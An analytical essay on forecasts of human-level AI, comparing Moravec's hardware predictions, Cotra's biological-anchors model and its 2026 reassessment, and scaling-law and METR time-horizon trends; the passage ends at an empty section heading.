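Moravec's most disputed forecast is the one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an imaginary Moravec says the book predicted "strong AI" for about 2010. In the book, though, 2010 is a date for hardware. Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the ten trillion operations per second needed for a humanlike computer before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030.

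The book gives later dates for machines that actually match people. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes its opening sentence: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means by 2038. Moravec also puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. Readers disagree about whether this means computing power or ability, but in a description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's site, it includes reasoning, perceiving and acting in the world. On either reading, Moravec did not predict human-level AI for 2010.

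In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, and predicted that $1,000 machines would match it in the 2020s. His dates for human-level ability varied that year. In one reply to a commentator he spoke of working patiently "towards AI around 2020". In the book *Robot*, he predicted human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050. The book described four generations of robots, each lasting a decade. The first, starting around 2010, would have the spatial sense of a lizard, and later generations would add a mouse's adaptability, a monkey's imagination and finally human reasoning.

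Over 22 years, the expected arrival of human-level machines moved from the 1980s to 2040. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that the brain estimate rose a hundredfold in that time, from about 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Hardware takes about seven years to improve that much if computing power doubles every year, and about thirteen if it doubles every two years. More of the delay came from a change in who was expected to pay for the machine. *Mind Children* gives two hardware dates twenty years apart, based on the same brain figure, one for a $10 million machine and the other for a $1,000 machine.

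### The forecasts in 2026

| Forecast | Hardware date | What happened | Date for human-level ability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 and 1978 | 10^12 operations per second for $1 million by 1986 | Early 2000s | Perhaps the 1980s | Wrong |
| Later versions of the article | The same power in a supercomputer by about 2000 | By 1998 | About 2000 | Wrong |
| 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million before 2010 | By 2004 | 2028 on one reading, 2038 for common robots | Open |
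| 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | About 2020 | As above | Open |
| 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s | Reached for some arithmetic, short of memory | 2040 in *Robot* | Open |

The 1976 hardware forecast was far too optimistic. By Moravec's later figures, a typical $10,000 workstation of the mid-1980s ran at about 1 MIPS, so a million dollars bought about 100 MIPS, not the million he had expected. Buying processors in bulk would have helped, but not by a factor of 10,000.

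The later hardware forecasts did much better. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and Moravec reports that together they ran at over 10 trillion operations per second. Several supercomputers had reached this speed by the early 2000s, earlier than the 2008 date given in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Moravec also predicted in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers would exceed his new estimate of the brain's computing power within a decade. In 2008 the American supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10^15 operations per second, ten times that estimate.

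His forecast for $1,000 machines is harder to score. By 2025, graphics cards costing less than $1,000 could do 100 trillion operations per second, but only at a low precision that is enough for neural networks and not for most other programs. Ordinary processors at that price were still hundreds of times slower. Moravec also estimated that a computer would need 100 million megabytes of memory to match the brain, one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections. A card with 16 gigabytes has about one six-thousandth of that.

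None of Moravec's predictions for 2028 or later has failed yet, but robots with human intelligence look very unlikely in 2028 because the leading teams complete only about 40% of simulated household tasks. That could change considerably by 2040. Moravec was already wrong about the order. He hoped for multipurpose robots by 2010 and expected human reasoning to come last, but machines proved famous theorems while there were still no reliable household robots.

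Moravec told Hanson that McCarthy, Newell and Simon made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought. Language models learn largely from written text, which records much of that surface. They also use the trillions of operations per second and the masses of accumulated knowledge that Moravec correctly said were necessary, but they did not need robots to come first.

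The lag between having the hardware and having human-level machines depends on which computers we count. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power about twenty years ago, but no system can yet do everything a person can. If we count only $1,000 computers, the lag has hardly begun, because they have barely reached that estimate. In *Robot*, Moravec expected human-level machines in 2040, ten to twenty years after the hardware.

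### Was the brain figure about right?

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the funding organization Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts on the same question and compared several methods of answering it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. These suggested that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%.

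Moravec's 10^14 falls within the range and is a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, a small difference when instructions and FLOP are only roughly comparable. But this is weak evidence for Moravec's method, and he may have reached a reasonable answer partly by luck. Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and it is unclear how much computation is needed to reproduce everything the retina does. Some newer neural network models of retinal cells also implied higher numbers.

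The range also leaves the hardware date very uncertain. Carlsmith lists Nvidia's V100 chip, which did about 10^14 FLOP per second and cost around $10,000 when he wrote. At that price, the low end of his range cost $1,000 and the high end $10 million. A rich company could have afforded either in 2020, but a household could have afforded only the low end. The brain estimate therefore matters much more for Moravec's forecast, which was about cheap machines, than for a forecast about what rich companies could buy.

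Carlsmith also asked a narrower question than Moravec did. He estimated how much computing would be enough to match people, given the right software. A more efficient design could need less computing than the brain uses. But he warned that the software might be very hard to create, so his figures, even if correct, do not imply that machines will match people soon after the hardware becomes available.

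### What a brain estimate cannot date

Yudkowsky's main objection, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, applies regardless of what Moravec predicted for 2010. He argues that the date of general AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of the first. The second is hard to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. Yudkowsky concludes that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast.

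He also thinks that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind with less computing than the brain uses. Neurons usually fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to work in parallel and can fit only about 100 sequential steps into a quick act of perception. A computer can run billions of steps in sequence, which lets it do some calculations with much less computing. But designers who know too little might need far more computing than the brain uses.

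Chess gives an idea of how much the third factor can change. In under twenty years, the move from Deep Blue's method to Stockfish 8's cut the computing power needed to play at Kasparov's level by a factor of about 47,000, which is equivalent to more than 15 doublings of hardware. In the dialogue, the imaginary Moravec says that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. This is fair for errors in measuring the brain, but a change of method can matter much more.

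Moravec would answer that the three factors are connected. Faster computers let researchers try more ideas, so knowledge grows along with computing power and doesn't depend on separate breakthroughs. The brain also provides some information about the third factor, because evolution built general intelligence with that much computing power and no understanding. *Mind Children*'s dates of 2028 to 2038 now look much better than most forecasts from 1988, which counts against the view that the method was worthless.

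Still, Yudkowsky's objection seems right about how precise such forecasts can be. Even if Moravec's hardware trend had been perfect, his date for human-level machines could still have been wrong by decades. The forecast for 2000 was decades too early. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective, praises Ajeya Cotra's later brain-based forecast for anticipating the AI boom but finds its dates around the 2050s too late to still be plausible.

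Moravec also misjudged who would buy the machines. When David Villa asked in 1998 why nobody should spend $20 million or more to build a human-level mind, Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions and that too few people saw the need. He expected AI to arrive only once computers were cheap, but companies have since spent that much on training single models. He did foresee that training would need bigger machines than running the finished program. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large collections of examples and copy the results into every robot. But he based his date for human-level machines only on the price of the robot's own computer.

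## Why does learning change how much compute is enough?

People wrote most of Deep Blue's chess knowledge, so its limit was the compute available for searching in the few minutes it had per move. A system that learns must first acquire its knowledge through training, which usually takes far more compute than running the trained system. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, while a similar program had beaten professional Go players running on only four chips.

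The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since even Deep Blue set some of its weights by analyzing thousands of master games. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, mentions this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, whereas Moravec had asked when people could afford a computer that matched the brain.

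### Running a mind and producing one

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A machine that performs 10^14 FLOP per second would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* likewise estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. Training takes a few months on giant supercomputers.

Cotra expected a much wider gap for a transformative model. She guessed that it would use about 10^16 FLOP for each second of work at human speed. This is ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for designs less efficient than evolution's. Her middle estimate for training such a model was about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. On a machine just fast enough to run it, training would take

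3 × 10^34 / 10^16 = 3 × 10^18 seconds

or about 95 billion years, seven times the age of the universe. To finish in 100 days, a laboratory would need hardware about 350 billion times as fast.

The year a $1,000 computer matches the brain is therefore a poor guide to when anyone could train a mind to run on it. The first such system would depend on the largest training run somebody was willing to pay for. But it wouldn't stay rare for long, because by the same arithmetic, the hardware that trained the model in 100 days could then run 350 billion copies at human speed, given enough memory.

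### The price of slow feedback

Cotra estimated training compute with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the calculation the model does per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. K × P^α is the number of such trials that training needs. She took K as about 1,700 and α as about 0.8 from studies of existing systems.

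A larger model takes more compute to train because each second of experience requires more calculation and the model needs more trials. If F and P both grow tenfold, training takes about 63 times as much compute (10 × 10^0.8).

Cotra tried the formula on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F = 10^11 and P = 3 × 10^9. She set the horizon at one hour, since people need hours to get good at a new game. Training would then take 65 billion trials of 3,600 seconds each, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

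The horizon H accounts for the slow feedback that makes running a hospital harder to learn than chess. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback almost immediately. If a model wrote novels and got a grade only for each finished book, each trial would require all the computation needed to write a book. Raising H from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the training compute by a million, even though the finished model doesn't need a faster computer to run.

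She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. One reason to expect long horizons was that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability evolution had selected for over whole lifetimes. But shorter horizons might be enough. Human judges can reward a promising step immediately, much as adults praise children for brushing their teeth, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota program trained with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about twenty, and made up for mediocre strategy with excellent fast combat.

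### Six guesses from biology

Nobody could measure how much compute a transformative model would need, so Cotra made six biological comparisons, called anchors. She used each one to estimate the compute required with 2020 methods, and weighted it by how likely she thought it was to be the right comparison.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
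| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback in up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
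| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this figure about a thousandfold, partly because learning programs need much more experience than people do. For example, a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

That still left a fair chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Cotra thought that somebody would have done it if it were possible, so she ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to values up to 10^27. This raised the anchor's median to 10^28. The argument assumes that companies quickly notice when they have enough hardware. In six-player poker, nobody noticed for about ten years that the hardware was sufficient, but the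 method was missing. Cotra's thresholds are for methods that people already had or could develop within a few years.

For the three horizon anchors, she assumed a network with about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Putting her central values into the formula with a horizon of 8.8 hours gives about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, several times her medium-horizon median. Her median differs because she combined wide ranges of values instead of single numbers.

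The genome anchor has the same brain-sized running compute but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She estimated that if the idea were right, a few million dollars should already have bought a model that learned video games as quickly as people do.

She estimated evolution's compute by multiplying about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^21 animals alive at a time, each doing about 10,000 FLOP per second, like a nematode worm. She thought engineers could probably use less compute, for example by keeping populations smaller and testing for intelligence more directly than nature did. She used the figure mainly as a high estimate of how much compute might be enough.

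### From the guesses to 2050

If we add up the weights from the top of the table, we reach 50% halfway through the medium-horizon anchor. The forecast's median date is therefore close to the year when a training run equivalent to 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods becomes affordable.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that varied with the anchor.

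Her starting point for 2025 was a $1 billion run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Over the next 25 years, ten price halvings make computing 1,024 times cheaper. Spending reaches its cap, which would be around $500 billion by 2050, or 500 times as much. Together these allow

4 × 10^26 × 1,024 × 500 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

If better algorithms halve the compute requirement every three years, they contribute another factor of about 320. The total is equivalent to 6.5 × 10^34 FLOP, about twice the medium-horizon median, so it passes that median slightly before 2050.

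Cotra's full calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She stated the median as 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In her cover post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

### What went wrong with the date

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043, which soon looked too late as well. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data since 2020 and its projections for the next few years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used this comparison to reassess Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026.

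The comparison uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Physical compute alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, as much as they had expected from hardware and algorithms together, and better algorithms added another factor of about 3.

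Their assumptions about spending and prices were close, but they ignored that companies could also train each model for longer. Their largest error was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by 200%. This error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She used a slower rate in her forecast because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a task nobody has managed yet. Alexander thinks this was backwards, because by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, so the simplest improvements were used up, while there was still plenty of room for improvement at the frontier.

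Her choice of benchmark distorted her estimate more than her caution did. Using the unadjusted 16 months, or 1.7 times a year, would have raised her figure for the growth of effective compute only from 3.6 to about 4.7 times a year.

The effect on the date follows from

years needed = orders of magnitude to cross / log10(yearly growth)

Alexander's round figure for the distance from 2020 to general AI is twelve orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, covering that distance takes 12/0.556 = 21.6 years, which gives a date of 2042. At 10.7 times a year, it takes 12/1.029 = 11.7 years, which gives 2032. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030. The simple calculation comes within two years of the model's dates both before and after that change.

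Growth of 3.6 times a year doesn't reproduce Cotra's 2050 because that rate is too high for most of the period she covered. Her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms after 2025 combine to give growth of only about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which leads to 2050. Her date was late partly because she underestimated algorithmic progress and partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

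Starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, the three growth rates would reach the medians of the anchors in these years:

| Anchor | 2.5 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

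In the last column, effective compute passed the lifetime median in 2025. Nothing as large as the Industrial Revolution followed, which counts against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight. Effective compute reaches the next median in 2028.

### What a tenfold error costs

How far an error in the threshold shifts the date depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Growth of compute | Tenfold error | Thousandfold error | Lifetime to evolution anchor |
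|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 5 years | 15 years | 65 years |
| 3.6 times a year | 1.8 years | 5.4 years | 23 years |
| 10.7 times a year | 1 year | 3 years | 13 years |

A hundredfold revision of the threshold, like Moravec's, moves the date by ten years if compute doubles every 18 months, but by only two if it grows 10.7-fold a year. While growth is this fast, a forecaster can know very little about the threshold and still get the decade right. The dates in Cotra's last column all fall between 2028 and 2037, for thresholds ranging from one based on feedback within seconds to one based on the whole of animal evolution.

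The growth rate then matters more than the threshold. At 3.6-fold growth a year instead of 10.7-fold, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about ten years longer. At the lower rate, a forecaster would have to overestimate the threshold by a factor of about 300,000 to push the forecast back as far. Cotra spent most of her effort on the threshold and, by her own account, the least on algorithmic progress.

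But compute can't keep growing at this rate for long. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 160-fold every four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Falling prices accounted for only a 1.39-fold increase each year, so spending must have been growing about 2.6-fold a year. If that continued, a system that cost $4.5 billion in 2024 would be followed by one costing around $190 billion in 2028 and another costing $1.2 trillion in 2030.

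If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030, but spending then stops rising and algorithms improve by only 30% a year, growth would fall to about 1.8-fold a year. That growth would come only from cheaper computing and better algorithms. The medium-horizon median would move from 2031 to about 2035, the long-horizon median from 2035 to 2048, and the evolution median from 2037 to 2060. A tenfold error in the threshold would again shift the date by almost four years. Small errors in the threshold would therefore have fairly little effect on forecasts of general AI around 2030, but if the true threshold is a few orders of magnitude higher, general AI could arrive decades later.

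### Do the anchors mean anything?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, would continue. If computing gets cheap enough, people can afford even an absurdly wasteful way of producing intelligence. In an aside, nostalgebraist added that the forecast for algorithms was also shaky, because Cotra had based it on little research.

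Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that a model can still help turn them into a date. He also expects general AI before Moore's law breaks down. But he concedes the broader point, since a complicated model turned out to depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. The objection seems right only in this broader form.

Changing those numbers can move the date a lot. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn kept Cotra's framework, changed the inputs, and got a median for AGI of 2030 or earlier. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for the growth of prices and algorithms. With ranges, it would have given a higher chance of early dates. Cotra's version put less than 10% on dates as early as the 2026 median. The framework can easily produce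 either 2030 or 2050, which is also a reason for suspicion, because people can adjust the inputs until the result matches what they already believed.

A rebuttal posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026 went further and rejected the anchors themselves. Nematodes make up most of the evolution anchor, but their nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how much computation a laboratory needs. Alexander argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the date. The rebuttal replied that if an economist's forecast included the Second Coming at one end and helpful aliens at the other, one would start to doubt the middle even if the extremes cancelled out.

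Averaging works well when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors. Multiplying rough estimates can also work when each quantity is roughly known. If five estimates are each off by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But Cotra's horizon length ranged over nine orders of magnitude, and estimating the other quantities more carefully could not offset that uncertainty.

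Alexander is right that the nematodes hardly affected the median, but this gives the medium-horizon anchor no independent support, as argued in the rebuttal. We can check the growth assumptions against what has happened since 2020, but nobody can test the threshold until somebody builds general AI. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters expected in 2026, but this is weak confirmation because some of them had started from Cotra's model.

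Alexander also argues that the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, since AI systems can do tasks that take people seconds or even hours and still aren't generally intelligent. He seems to mix up two meanings of "horizon". Cotra means the time it takes to get useful feedback in training, while the measurements he cites track the length of tasks a finished model can complete. A model that learned from quick feedback and then managed day-long tasks would be evidence for her short-horizon anchor. Effective compute also had not reached the anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP by 2026, even at the faster growth rate.

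The two sides also disagree about what caused the recent progress. Around 2024, developers began letting models do much more calculation before answering, so running compute again became a way to improve results. Alexander regards this as a kink in an otherwise predictable trend. The rebuttal describes it as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had said would upset the forecast, because it improved models without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. One reply in the discussion was that the method is limited because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. On either view, a threshold for training compute alone is incomplete, as it was for Hex.

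In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy accepts most of the criticisms of the anchors but defends using them to set limits on the date. The evolution anchor suits this purpose best, since engineers may only need to do no worse than natural selection for that much compute to be enough. Cotra gave a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. But a limit on the compute needed gives a limit on the date only if available compute keeps growing, and the slowdown after 2030 moves this date limit from 2037 to about 2060.

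## Does general AI improve with computing power as chess did?

In 1983 a forecaster could place chess programs and Kasparov on the same scale, and estimate how much a program's position on it would improve with ten times the compute. Language models, the most general AI systems so far, also improve steadily with compute. Researchers have built several scales for measuring them, but nobody has shown what score on any of these scales corresponds to general AI.

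### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. If it gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over many tokens.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others found that loss falls as a power of training compute, a relationship known as a scaling law. One common form is

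loss = floor + A/C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their data. The floor is there because nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put it at 1.9 for the text they used. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.9 and α is 0.15, roughly the value that a DeepMind study of 2022 implies. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes 29% of the loss above the floor:

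| Training compute | Loss | Perplexity (e^loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 2.61 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 9.5 |

A perplexity of 11 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens. Laboratories can use small models to predict the loss of a far larger one, much as Jones used small Hex boards to predict results on large ones.

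It is harder to predict what a larger model will be able to do than to predict its loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a mathematical proof are easy to guess, so a model that learns to get the one difficult step right might hardly lower its loss. A model might also lower its loss by learning more names and dates without getting any better at proofs.

Loss also doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but warned against relying on loss alone. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index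 of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Test scores are closer to ability than loss is, and they behave a lot like chess results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale by assuming that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

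C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. This is the Elo formula with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how scores on one test rise with compute. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and a set of difficult exam questions called MMLU-Pro. Ten times the training compute added 0.79 to ln(score/(1 − score)), after they allowed for each model's developer and release period. That would take a model from 50% to 69%, and a second tenfold increase would take it to 83%. The same change in the odds at chess corresponds to

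0.79 × 400/ln 10 ≈ 137 Elo points

This is less than the 242 points in the chess regression, but the chess figure also includes gains from better software. With its software unchanged, Stockfish 8 gained between 80 and 750 points per tenfold increase in computing power, depending on how fast it was already running. So language models improve about as much with computing power as chess programs do.

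I wouldn't be right to read much into the exact number, though, because it depends on the exam.

If all the questions were equally hard, a model's score would rise from very low to very high over a much smaller increase in compute.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

The best-known scale for AI agents measures a task by how long it takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, explains the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for working on a computer, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve of the form

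chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, the length at which it should succeed half the time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long agents take to do them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

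METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports METR's original finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026), which puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

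A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person three working days. METR's testers know as little about each task as a new employee would, so they take longer than somebody familiar with the project. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in the November tests had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

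Some work needs more than a 50% chance of success. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter and did not reach three hours until April 2026.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the Elo scale, by contrast, a 200-point lead predicts the same score at any rating. The small difference in difficulty between short tasks may explain part of the early growth in horizons, but horizons have kept growing at the same pace well beyond 30 minutes.

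ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty about human completion times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so even this error would hardly affect a long-range forecast.

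### Where the trend leads

If the best horizon was 27 hours in November 2026, simple extrapolation gives these dates:

| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | Early 2027 | Early 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |

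In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated their own capability scale and projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. If they meant calendar weeks, that is about 2,900 hours, close to the 2,200 hours projected from METR's current trend for the same month. The two results are not independent, because Ho and colleagues used METR's data to convert capability into hours.

None of these rows gives the date of general AI. In chess, the target was Kasparov's rating, which was on the same scale as the programs' ratings. People have no comparable position on METR's scale, because the time they take to complete tasks defines it. One could set the target at a month, arguing that a worker who can manage a month-long project can manage most things, or at ten years, arguing that general AI requires learning a profession over that time. The faster trend reaches those two targets only two years apart.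 But a very long horizon in software would not show that a model could run a hospital or cook dinner. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Longer horizons are also harder to check. To time three people on each of 100 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for about 50,000 hours of work, or 25 years of full-time work for one person.

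### Compute or algorithms?

Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The best model in the last period they studied, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best in the first, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Improvements in methods shared across the field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends heavily on the starting point. Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the study's formula of six operations per parameter for each token. GPT-4, which was already available in March 2023, took about 25 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. Starting from GPT-4 would cut the growth to about 200-fold. GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate.

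Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates were typically too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

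These Claude models therefore used less than five times GPT-4's training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs three years after GPT-4 would use about 125 times as much compute as it did. The Claude models used far less than that and were still much better than GPT-4. But these figures cover only single training runs, not the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train the models.

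Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of algorithms more directly. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where b rises as methods improve. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

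Fivefold growth in compute adds another 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units a year. Together, compute and algorithms give 0.57 units a year, close to the 0.55 by which the best models improved. Each accounts for about half of the total, as Grace estimated for chess. But k comes from only three families of models, and the estimated yearly efficiency gain ranges from a factor of 1, which would mean algorithms contributed nothing, to a factor of 50.

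### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

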